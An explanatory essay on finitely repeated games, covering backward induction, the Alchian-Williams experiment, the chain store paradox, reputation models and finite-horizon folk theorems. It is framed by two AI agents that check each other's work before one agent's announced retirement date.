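# Known retirement dates and the breakdown of cooperation among AI agents: finitely repeated games from 1950 to 2026

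## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the last round, 1950–1957

In a finitely repeated game, the same players play a single game a fixed number of times, and all of them know that number from the start. Game theorists have argued about such games since 1950, mostly because standard assumptions imply that if players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, they will never cooperate at all. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Yet people often cooperate through most of the game. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) starts from this mismatch.

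The same problem can come up between machines. Suppose two AI agents, working for different companies, check each other's work every day. Checking uses a little of each agent's computing budget, but each gains more from being checked than it uses on checking. Then the developer of one agent publishes a retirement date, as AI companies now do for their models, after which the agent will answer no more requests. On the last day, neither agent can expect anything in return for checking the other's work. Does the date change what they do on the days before it?

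### One round, two rounds, any number of rounds

Each day's exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (do the favor) or defect (skip it). The standard payoffs are these, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

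The game that players repeat is called the stage game. Repetition seems to help because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The bluntest response is a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Against a trigger strategy, a player who breaks off cooperation gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). When many rounds remain, the loss far outweighs the gain. In the last round, however, there are no later rounds in which to punish a defection.

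Take two rounds. When round 2 arrives, the players have already banked their points from round 1, and nothing they do now can alter them. What remains is one ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no future, so both defect and each gets 1. Now go back to round 1. Both players can work out that round 2 will bring each of them 1 point whatever happens today. The totals they are really choosing between are therefore the standard payoffs with 1 added everywhere:

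| Totals over two rounds | B cooperates in round 1 | B defects in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates in round 1** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A defects in round 1** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting in round 1 gives a player a two-round total of 6 points instead of 4 if the other cooperates in that round, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects, so both defect in round 1 as well. Each finishes with 2 points, but would have earned 6 if both had cooperated throughout.

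The same step works for a game of any length. Suppose both players will defect in the last *k* rounds no matter what happened earlier. Each will earn *k* points from those rounds, which adds *k* to every cell of the table for the round just before. Defecting in that round still earns more, since 5 + *k* is more than 3 + *k* and 1 + *k* is more than *k*, so both players defect there too. In a game of *N* rounds, starting with *k* = 1 and repeating the step *N* − 1 times shows that both defect in every round. Over 100 rounds, each player earns 100 points instead of the 300 they would earn if both always cooperated. Solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction, and the resulting collapse of cooperation is called unraveling.

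The trigger strategy fails in the two-round game because A can threaten to defect tomorrow if B defects today, but A is going to defect tomorrow anyway. To influence B, A would have to promise to cooperate tomorrow if B cooperates today, and A will have no reason to keep that promise. In 1975, Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a formal test. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the two are best replies to each other from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard result that when the players know the number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both to defect at every point.

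Cooperation also fails the weaker test of Nash equilibrium. If a pair of strategies leads either player to cooperate, there must be a last round in which someone does. A player who cooperates in that round could gain 1 or 2 points by defecting then and in every later round. The other player was already going to defect in all the later rounds, so they can't punish the change, and the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. The game has many Nash equilibria, but both players defect in every round of each one, and the equilibria differ only in what the players would have done in situations that never arise.

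The unraveling can be seen as a race to defect first. Over 100 rounds, two players who always cooperate get 300 points each. If B plays a trigger strategy, A can get 302 by defecting only in round 100. If both do that, each gets 298. A can then get 300 by defecting from round 99 on, and if B follows, each gets 296. At every stage, the first player to defect a round earlier gains 2 points, but once the other follows, both have 2 points fewer than before. This continues until both defect from round 1.

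### What the players have to believe

The steps require different assumptions, though they look alike. In the last round, A needs to know only its own payoffs, because defecting gives it a higher payoff no matter how B chooses its move.

In the next-to-last round, self-interest alone is no longer enough to make A defect. Suppose A thinks that B will cooperate in this round, and that in the last round B will cooperate if A cooperates now and defect otherwise. A then earns 3 + 5 = 8 points by cooperating now and defecting in the last round, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting in both. A purely selfish A therefore cooperates in the next-to-last round. For A to defect there, it must believe that B is also self-interested and will defect in the last round whatever A does.

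David Hume described both parts of this problem two centuries before game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his case of two neighboring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help. But the one who would have to help first reasons, "I have no kindness for you, and know you have as little for me." Because he knows his neighbor has no kindness for him, he expects no help tomorrow and gives none today, and both lose their harvests.

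Each earlier round adds another layer of belief. A will defect with three rounds left only if A expects B to defect in the next round, and B will do that only if B expects A to defect in the last round. So A needs a belief about B's belief about A. In a game of 100 rounds, defection in the first round depends on 99 such layers. Game theorists usually cover all these layers by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

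The backward argument assumes a lot, and a small doubt about any of its assumptions can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Even if both players have cooperated for fifty rounds, the argument implies that A should be sure B will defect in the next, although B has never done so. Some philosophers have concluded that the assumptions undermine themselves, since a player who acted "irrationally" early on might give the other good reason to cooperate, and both would be better off.

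The first step of the argument also requires a stage game with only one equilibrium. Play in the last round is then settled in advance, so it can't reward or punish anything earlier. If the stage game had two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, the players could agree to finish on the better one after good behavior and on the worse one otherwise, and neither would want to deviate in the last round.

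The backward argument also requires both players to know which round is last, and to know that the other knows. If agent A has read the retirement notice and agent B hasn't, B has no final round to reason back from. A may then keep cooperating for quite a while, because B still has reason to return favors. A public notice removes much of that reason to cooperate, since each agent can assume the other has seen it. If another round may always follow, the backward argument can't start.

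### Alchian against Williams

The first experiment on the question is as old as the prisoner's dilemma itself. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in California, had two colleagues play the same game 100 times in a row. The players were Armen Alchian, of UCLA, and John D. Williams, of RAND. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, they communicated only their choices, and each kept the sum of his winnings over the hundred plays. The payoffs, in pennies, were lopsided in Williams's favor:

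| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defection is still the better choice for each man whatever the other does. If both had defected throughout, as equilibrium theory predicts, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65.

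Alchian cooperated in 68 of the hundred rounds and Williams in 78, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a course page that draws on William Poundstone's history of the subject. Only one breakdown fits both these counts and the players' earnings: both men cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Alchian alone defected in 18, and Williams alone defected in 8. The theory allowed for no cooperation in any round.

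Both players wrote comments as they played, many of them about fairness. Alchian began by expecting both players to defect, while Williams saw early on that they could gain by cooperating. After ten or so rounds they had mostly settled into cooperation, but Alchian kept slipping in a defection because Williams was earning twice as much. Williams punished him the next time. The LessWrong post *fairness vs goodness* quotes Williams writing in the log, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way," and Alchian complaining, "He won't share." Going by the final earnings, Alchian's tactic cost Williams more than it cost Alchian. Williams finished 35 cents short of his full cooperative total and Alchian 10 cents short of his.

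According to Stanford's summary of their comments, both men seem to have realized that defecting in round 100 made sense, since nobody could retaliate afterward. Alchian also wanted to start defecting before Williams did, an idea he reached with no theory to guide him. The two cooperated without a break from round 83 to round 98, then Alchian defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100. (A commenter on the LessWrong post reads the log differently and has Williams still cooperating in the last round.) On either reading, they lost about two rounds of cooperation out of a hundred because they knew when the game would end.

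This session is weak evidence because it had only one pair of players, the stakes were pennies, and the unequal payoffs gave Alchian a reason to defect that had nothing to do with the game ending. It does show that two clever people who knew which round was last could see the first steps of the backward argument and not follow it very far.

Flood and Dresher went further and took the result as evidence that people do not generally play Nash equilibria. They thought a cooperative principle of splitting the difference would explain such games better. Flood's 1958 paper *Some Experimental Games* covers six studies, including this experiment, and applies the same principle to bargains such as the sale of a used car.

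John Nash, who had defined the equilibrium in question, disagreed with them, and Flood printed his reply. Nash objected that the experimenters had treated the session as a hundred separate tests when it was one long game. A strategy in that game is a complete plan that includes responses to whatever the other player does. Nash granted that constant defection was still the only true equilibrium, but he pointed out that a pair of trigger strategies comes very close to being one, and would be one if the stopping point were indeterminate. The pair comes close because a player could gain little by deviating from it. Against a partner who cooperated throughout, defecting in round 100 alone would have raised Alchian's total from 50 cents to 50.5 cents and Williams's from $1.00 to $1.01.

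Nash also doubted that anyone could reason backward through a hundred rounds. He compared it to the hangman's paradox, in which a condemned man who has been promised a surprise execution rules out the last possible day, then the day before, and so on through every day. He thought people facing such a long chain of reasoning would behave roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and a few tests of the opponent's nerve along the way. This describes rounds 83 to 100 fairly well. Nash was surprised by how much money the two players had failed to win. He suggested rotating the opponents and hiding past choices until the end, which would have removed the interaction between rounds. Flood and Dresher did not change their interpretation after hearing his comments.

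### Luce and Raiffa's doubts

Neither side hurried to publicize the argument. It reached a wide audience in 1957 through *Games and Decisions*, a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that also contains the earliest known use of the name "prisoner's dilemma" in print. Their version has two suspects in separate cells. According to Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), each suspect gets eight years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that one serves three months and the other serves ten years.

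Luce and Raiffa then considered the game repeated a known number of times. The last play is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the play before it can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier play, back to the first. Luce and Raiffa found no error in this argument, but they doubted that sensible people, themselves included, would play this way.

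Raiffa had some evidence for the doubt from informal trials he had run around the time of the RAND session, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved in line with backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the finding apparently went into a 1951 report to the Office of Naval Research but not into the later, more widely available versions.

The proof still holds, but it assumes that players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, and real players may not. Early findings about how real players behave conflicted. By 1960 the idea that reasonable people will cooperate once the game repeats was known as the "Luce and Raiffa conjecture", and experiments with low levels of cooperation had led to the verdict that it was unsubstantiated. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, described techniques that produced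 considerably more cooperation, and attributed the disagreement to differences in how economists and psychologists ran their experiments.

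## The chain store paradox and the reputation answer, 1978–1982

Reinhard Selten, who devised the subgame-perfect test, shared Luce and Raiffa's doubts about backward induction. He found a game about price wars in which those doubts are harder to explain away. Selten (1974) first set out the game in a working paper, *The chain store paradox*, which a journal published in 1978.

### Twenty towns

A chain store has one branch in each of 20 towns. Each town also has one local business that could open a rival shop. These possible entrants decide one after another whether to enter, and everyone sees each decision before the next. If one enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both.

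| | Store's points | Entrant's points |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 5 | 1 |
| **Entrant enters, store shares** | 2 | 2 |
| **Entrant enters, store fights** | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the store would lose 2 points by fighting, and there are no later entrants to frighten. The store therefore shares, and the entrant, who can foresee this, comes in. In the town before it, the store would also lose 2 points by fighting and could not change what happens in the last town, so it shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 businesses enter, and the store collects 40 points instead of the 100 it would have collected if they had all stayed out.

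Suppose the store plans to fight anyone who enters in the first 17 towns and to share only in the last three. If the entrants expect this, the first 17 stay out, and the store collects 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91 points. Even if ten of the 17 enter anyway and the store fights them all, it still ends with 41 points, one more than it gets under backward induction.

Selten accepted the induction as logically correct but still found deterrence more convincing, and he expected well-informed players to disobey the theory. He thought the chain store was a harder case than the prisoner's dilemma. One can explain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by supposing that players come to care about more than the points as they play. Selten found that kind of explanation less satisfactory for a store fighting off newcomers.

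Selten's own explanation was that people decide at three levels: routine, imagination and reasoning. At the routine level, they do what worked in similar situations before. At the imagination level, they picture how events would probably unfold after each choice. At the reasoning level, they analyze the problem logically from explicit assumptions. Game theory allows only reasoning, but Selten thought a person may reach a different answer at each level and then choose among the answers by routine. Someone can therefore understand the induction and not act on it. In the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten describes the story as a convenient way to present a game and warns against taking it as a model of a real situation.

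The chain store game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that the backward-induction outcome is not its only Nash outcome. In another Nash equilibrium, the store would fight every entrant, so nobody enters. The store loses nothing by making this threat because it never has to carry it out. This equilibrium fails only the stricter test of subgame perfection, since a store that faced an entrant in the last town would share the market. The paradox therefore depends on how firmly the entrants believe that the store would never carry out its threat.

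Rosenthal, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, challenged that belief in 1981. He proposed that players in such games should assign a probability to every later move and then choose as they would in a one-person decision problem. An entrant who had watched the store fight several times could then expect it to fight again. This gives the intuitive outcome, but the analyst has to assume the entrants' reactions. The next step was to derive those reactions from the game itself.

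### A small doubt about the store

Three papers in one 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* took that step. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's game but made the entrants slightly unsure what the store wants. Only the store knows whether it is ordinary or tough. It is almost certainly an ordinary store that would rather share than fight, but there is a small chance that it is a tough one that does better by fighting even in a single town.

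| | Entrant | Ordinary store | Tough store |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| **Entrant enters, store shares** | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| **Entrant enters, store fights** | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *a* is more than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1. Selten's numbers fit this pattern, because subtracting 2 from the store's points and 1 from the entrant's, then halving the results, gives *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5.

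The store's reputation, *p*, is the probability the entrants assign to the store being tough. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, when *k* towns remain, including the entrant's own, the entrant stays out if *p* is greater than *b* to the power *k* and enters if *p* is smaller.

The rule comes from working backward. An entrant gains *b* if the store shares and loses 1 − *b* if it fights, so it should stay out when the chance of a fight is above *b*. In the last town only a tough store fights, so the chance of a fight is *p* and the threshold for *p* is *b*.

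With two towns left, an ordinary store might fight as well, to keep the last entrant away. Fighting is worthwhile only if it raises the store's reputation to *b*. By Bayes' rule, its reputation after a fight is *p* divided by the overall chance of a fight, so that chance has to be *p*/*b*. The current entrant stays out if the chance is above *b*, which means *p* is above *b*². Each additional town multiplies the threshold by *b*.

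Because the threshold shrinks so quickly, a tiny doubt is enough to deter entry. Suppose *b* = 0.5 and the chance that the store is tough is one in a thousand. With ten towns left, the threshold is 1/1,024, just below one in a thousand, so the entrant stays out. With nine left, it is 1/512, and the entrant comes in. In Selten's game the first 11 entrants would stay out, and an ordinary store could expect 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73 points instead of 40.

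The same calculation for other starting doubts, in Selten's points, looks like this:

| Chance that the store is tough | Towns left when entry begins | Ordinary store's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 91 |

If the entrants' doubt is one in ten, the equilibrium protects 17 towns and exposes three, the same split as in the deterrence plan. Halving the doubt exposes only about one more town, however long the game is. As the number of towns grows, an ordinary store's average approaches 5 points a town if the entrants have any doubt, and stays at 2 if they have none.

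The store gets most of this without fighting anybody. In the early towns, an ordinary store would certainly fight an entrant, because sharing the market even once would prove that it is ordinary, and every later business would then enter. Potential entrants know this, so they stay away.

### The last few towns

Near the end, neither side can be sure what the other will do. Kreps and Wilson work through an example in which the store has a one-in-ten chance of being tough. Entrants stay out until three towns are left. The threshold for deterring entry is then 1/8, which is higher than 1/10, so the next business enters.

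An ordinary store can't have a predictable response to this. If ordinary stores always shared here, entrants would be certain that any store that fought was tough, and the last two would stay out. An ordinary store would then lose 2 points by fighting and gain 6, so it would want to fight. But if ordinary stores always fought here, entrants would learn nothing from a fight. The store's reputation would stay at 1/10, the next entrant would come in anyway, and the store would have lost 2 points for nothing.

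The only remaining possibility is that an ordinary store chooses at random, fighting one time in three. Tough stores always fight, so the overall chance of a fight is 40%. Fighting raises a store's reputation from 1/10 to 1/4, because tough stores make up a quarter of those that fight.

A reputation of 1/4 is the threshold with two towns left, so the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out two times in three. Those odds also make the store indifferent between fighting and sharing in the town before, because by fighting it gives up 2 points for a two-thirds chance of earning 3 extra points in the next town. If the next business enters, an ordinary store again fights one time in three, and fighting raises its reputation to 1/2, the threshold for the last town. If the business stays out, the store has no chance to fight, so its reputation remains at 1/4 and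 the last entrant is certain to come in. In the last town an ordinary store always shares.

Kreps and Wilson used sequential equilibrium, a new concept, because subgame perfection rules out too little when players are unsure whom they face. In a sequential equilibrium, players hold beliefs at every point in the game, update them by Bayes' rule where it applies, and act in their own best interest given those beliefs. Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that was expected to have zero probability, so some odd equilibria remain. In one, entrants treat a fight as evidence that the store is not tough, so even a tough store shares the market. Kreps and Wilson ruled this out by requiring that fighting never lower a store's reputation for toughness. With that condition, equilibrium play is unique except at borderline values of the initial probability that the store is tough.

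They conceded that the model favors reputation in one respect. A single peaceful response permanently destroys the store's reputation, which makes it especially worth protecting.

A reputation is also worth less when the other side is building one too. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson had the store face the same rival repeatedly, unsure whether that rival was tough, meaning that it would profit from entering even if it met a price war. Two ordinary firms may then fight for a long time, each losing money in every round and hoping the other will give in first, which Kreps and Wilson compare to a game of chicken. The longer they fight, the more convinced each becomes that the other is tough.

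### Doubt about what others know

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) independently reached the same kind of result with a different source of doubt. In its model, an established firm never profits from fighting within a single market. But the entrants think there is a small chance that the firm ignores profits and follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing. A player who follows a fixed rule regardless of incentives is now called a commitment type.

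Milgrom and Roberts also let firms differ in how much a price war costs them, and let entrants differ in how good their alternatives are. A firm that is willing to fight with a given number of markets left is also willing to fight when more are left. Early on, once the firm has fought, nearly all the businesses that enter have such poor alternatives that they would accept a price war, and sharing becomes common only toward the end.

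Both papers traced the weakness in Selten's argument to its assumption of common knowledge. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with a version in which every entrant knows that the store is ordinary but isn't sure whether the others know. An early entrant then stays out for fear that the store will fight to impress the others. The store may fight even when it knows that every entrant knows it is ordinary, provided later entrants might think it doesn't know this.

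This is a good reason to distrust the backward argument in real markets, where nobody is that well informed. But it doesn't resolve Selten's original puzzle, because his players are that well informed. Trockel (1986) made this objection in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. He agreed that anyone modeling actual market entry need not worry about the paradox, and then asked what fully informed players should do. Suppose seven businesses have trusted the induction and entered, and the store has fought all seven. If this scares off the next nine, the store has earned 45 points, already more than the 40 it would get by sharing everywhere. The store therefore has a sensible motive for fighting, and the eighth business has some reason to be afraid of entering.

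To formalize this, Trockel had the store fix its response in each town before learning whether anyone would enter. Deterrence is then consistent with sequential equilibrium even if entrants have no doubt about the store's payoffs. But he admitted that this reverses the order of moves in Selten's story. The order matters a good deal, because a store already committed to a price war can't reconsider after seeing a rival open.

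### Reputation in the prisoner's dilemma

The remaining paper in the 1982 issue applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, supposed that one player might be a tit-for-tat player, who cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The model is now standard, and the teaching notes *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) call its four creators the "Gang of Four."

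A simpler calculation already shows why a little doubt matters. Suppose everyone knows that A is selfish. B is probably selfish too, but with probability *e* B is a commitment type who plays the trigger strategy. Suppose also that selfish players defect in every round, as the backward argument requires. A can go along with this, or can test B by cooperating in round 1. If B cooperates as well, A continues to cooperate until the last round and defects there. If B defects, A defects from then on. With the standard payoffs and *N* rounds, A's totals are:

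| | B is the trigger type | B is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A always defects** | *N* + 4 | *N* |
| **A tests B** | 3*N* + 2 | *N* − 1 |

A loses 1 point by testing B if B is selfish, and gains 2*N* − 2 points if B is the trigger type. The test pays off on average when *e* × (2*N* − 2) is more than 1 − *e*, or equivalently when *N* is more than (1 + *e*)/(2*e*). In games that long, permanent defection is no longer an equilibrium, because A would do better by testing B. The game needs at least 6 rounds if the chance of a trigger type is 10%, 51 if it is 1%, and 501 if it is 0.1%. These numbers are the same if the commitment type plays tit-for-tat.

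If A is going to test B, a selfish B should also reconsider defecting from the start. In a 100-round game, if B defects at once against a cooperating A, B gets 5 points and then 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104. If B instead imitates the trigger type through round 98 and then defects twice, B gets 300, provided A cooperates for as long as B does. Selfish players therefore have good reason to behave like the commitment type, and most of the cooperation in such a game comes from selfish players imitating that type.

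A selfish B stops pretending by the second-to-last round and defects in both of the last two, because A is selfish and will defect in the last one whatever happens. Knowing this, A cooperates with two rounds left only if the chance that B is a real trigger type is above 1/3. If that chance began at 1%, it can get that high only if selfish players would probably have defected by then. So selfish players have to start defecting at random somewhat earlier, and those who keep cooperating look more likely to be real trigger types, just as stores that keep fighting look more likely to be tough.

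Kreps and colleagues did not work out this final stretch in full because it was so complicated. They did prove that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper bound that depends on the payoffs and on the chance of a tit-for-tat player, but not on *N*. In a game ten times as long, nearly all the added rounds are therefore cooperative.

The proof compares what B can gain from defecting with what B can gain from continuing to imitate tit-for-tat. The baseline is the 1 point a round that each player gets from mutual defection. If B ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, both players know that B is selfish, and the unraveling argument applies to the rest of the game. B gains at most 4 points in total over the baseline by exposing itself in this way.

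When both players are still cooperating with *n* rounds left, A gives some probability *q* to B's being a tit-for-tat player. A can cooperate until B defects and defect from then on. Against a tit-for-tat player this earns 2 points a round above the baseline, and against a selfish B it loses at most 1 point in total. A's expected gain is therefore at least 2*qn* − 1 points.

Finally, a player who uses tit-for-tat never finishes more than 5 points behind the opponent. A can defect once while B cooperates, but B then defects until A cooperates and takes the same loss. B therefore does almost as well as A by imitating tit-for-tat. B's gain from imitation rises with the number of rounds left, while the gain from exposure stays at 4 points, so B imitates for certain when enough rounds remain.

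With the standard payoffs, "enough" means more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds. That is more than 62 rounds if the chance of a tit-for-tat player is 10%, and more than 602 if it is 1%, so at 1% the theorem guarantees nothing about a 100-round game. These thresholds are far higher than the 6 and 51 of the simple case because the theorem guarantees cooperation in every equilibrium, while the simple case only shows when permanent defection stops being stable.

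The true numbers may be much smaller. Kreps and colleagues tested their formulas on a case in which the other player is certain to play tit-for-tat. One formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although the correct answer is only the last round. The theorem also limits the number of defections but not their timing, and some equilibria include a few early ones. In any equilibrium that the players could not both improve on, all defection comes near the end.

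Here, too, the doubt can be about what the other player knows instead of about its character. Suppose A knows that B is selfish, but B isn't sure that A knows. B plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving A. A isn't deceived but acts as if it were, because the pretense makes both better off. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation still lasts until near the end when the uncertainty is any number of levels further up, such as in what A thinks B thinks A knows.

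Later experiments with people tested this account of cooperation directly, including Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### Which types are possible?

These results depend on what the players are unsure about. A small chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat is enough to force cooperation in a long enough game. Kreps and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which nobody follows a fixed rule, but each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one equilibrium, but so is defection throughout. If only one player's preference is in doubt, defection throughout is the only equilibrium.

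Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get any result by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly enough. The analysis would then come down to choosing the initial doubts, and "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this."

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved much of this suspicion correct in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In a game with no last round, patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets more than the others could hold them down to. They proved that a long game with a known end can produce this whole range too, depending on which commitment type is assumed, however small that type's probability.

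Any payoffs better than mutual defection can be supported by a pattern of play that produces them. There need only be a small chance that each player is a type who follows the pattern as long as everybody else has, and defects for good after any departure. Selfish players will then follow the pattern too until close to the end. If the pattern is constant cooperation, this type is the trigger player of the simple case.

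But A could just as well cooperate in every round while B defects in every second one. A then averages 1.5 points a round and B averages 4. A accepts this because mutual defection would bring only 1. Or the players could cooperate in one round out of 50 and defect in the rest, for an average of 1.04 each. If theorists can choose the types freely, they can therefore explain nearly constant cooperation, nearly constant defection and one-sided exploitation equally well.

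Fudenberg and Maskin replied to their own objection by saying that if every equilibrium needs a particular kind of irrational player, people can argue about which kinds are believable. There is a good case for tit-for-tat, which is short and easy to recognize, and Kreps and colleagues could point out that it had just won a computer tournament of prisoner's dilemma strategies run by Robert Axelrod. A type that defects in every second round seems more contrived, but not absurd, given how Alchian played against Williams. Such judgments can narrow the choice of types, but they need evidence about actual players, which the theorems do not supply.

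Games like the chain store's allow a stronger reply. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. If there is any chance, however small, that the long-lived player is committed to the action it would most like to be committed to, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets close to the payoff that this commitment would bring, or more. Opponents who keep seeing the same action eventually expect it and respond accordingly. Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation* (2016), also allow for an unlimited list of other possible types, so the analyst only has to avoid ruling out the most useful type, rather than pick exactly the right one.

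The result needs a qualification even for the chain store, because Fudenberg and Levine assumed that both sides move at the same time. Under that assumption, opponents always see what the lasting player did. But in the chain store game, when a business stays out of a town, nobody finds out whether the store would have fought.

The 1989 result gives no reason to expect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent who plays only once will defect whatever the long-run player has committed to, so the long-run player's best commitment is also to defect, which earns 1 point a round. Cooperation needs two players who will meet again, each with something to lose, and the outcome for such pairs still depends on which types they think they might be facing.

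## Games with more than one equilibrium per round, 1985–1995

In the reputation models, players cooperate because they are slightly unsure of each other. Players with no such doubts can also cooperate in a game with a known end if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that under fairly weak conditions, a long enough game of this kind allows almost any pattern of payoffs, including those from nearly constant cooperation.

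### A last round that can reward or punish

Suppose A and B play a game with three actions, C, D and E. C and D resemble cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma, with slightly different payoffs. E is a joint activity that benefits the players only if both choose it.

| | B plays C | B plays D | B plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
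| **A plays E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

D,D and E,E are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0 in the first case and from 3 points to 0 in the second. Both players prefer E,E to D,D. C,C is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to D gets 5 points instead of 4.

Shared standards often work like D and E. Two offices that exchange files may both be better off with a new format than with the old one, but neither gains by switching alone, so either format can remain in use.

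Now let A and B play twice, with this plan: both play C in round 1, then E in round 2 if both complied, and D in round 2 otherwise. Since E,E and D,D are both equilibria, neither player wants to depart from the plan in round 2, whichever of them it calls for. In round 1, the players are choosing between these totals:

| Totals over two rounds | B plays C first | B plays D first | B plays E first |
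|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays C first** | 7, 7 | 1, 6 | 1, 1 |
| **A plays D first** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A plays E first** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

A player who complies gets 4 + 3 = 7 points, and one who defects in round 1 gets 5 + 1 = 6. Cooperation in round 1 is therefore part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though both players know that round 2 is the last. The last round adds 3 points to the cooperative cell and 1 to all the others, whereas in the two-round prisoner's dilemma it added 1 to every cell.

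The plan also requires the players to care enough about round 2. In a similar game in Ray's *Repeated Games* (2006), the plan holds if a point tomorrow is worth at least a third of a point today. With the numbers used here, it has to be worth at least half a point.

In a game of *N* rounds, the players can cooperate in every round but the last and then play E. If anyone departs from this, both play D from then on. A player who defects one round before the end gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in the last. A player who defects earlier also gains 1 point, but loses 3 in each remaining cooperative round as well as the 2 at the end. Each player's total is 4(*N* − 1) + 3, or 399 points over 100 rounds, compared with 400 for constant cooperation and 100 for constant D.

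One final round of E isn't always enough to deter defection. If playing D against C earned 8 points, a defector would gain 4, more than the 2 points at stake in one round of E. The players could then finish with three rounds of E, which would put 6 points at stake. Three rounds would be enough for a game of any length, so the average score per round in a long game would still be close to 4.

### What the theorem requires

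Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the original, for games with no last round, was widely known in the field before anyone published it. Benoit and Krishna's version applies to games with a known end. It covers any average payoffs that a mixture of the stage game's outcomes could produce and that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. If the game is long enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium comes as close to those averages as desired.

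Among other conditions, the theorem requires that each player get different payoffs in at least two equilibria of the stage game, so that the closing rounds can reward or punish every player. In the general proof, the players spend the last rounds cycling through each player's favorite equilibrium. If someone cheats near the end, they play the cheater's worst equilibrium for the remaining rounds instead.

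The other condition concerns the range of possible payoffs. If each outcome of a three-player game is plotted as a point in space, the points and their mixtures must fill a solid volume, which they would not if two of the players always received the same payoff. This matters because punishing a cheater can lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they need a reward afterward that the cheater does not share. Fudenberg and Maskin used the same condition for games with no last round. With only two players, the finite-horizon theorem holds without it, as Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) implies.

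When the game is long, the closing rounds are a small part of it, and there is room for punishments earlier in the game and for cycles of play that produce the desired average payoffs.

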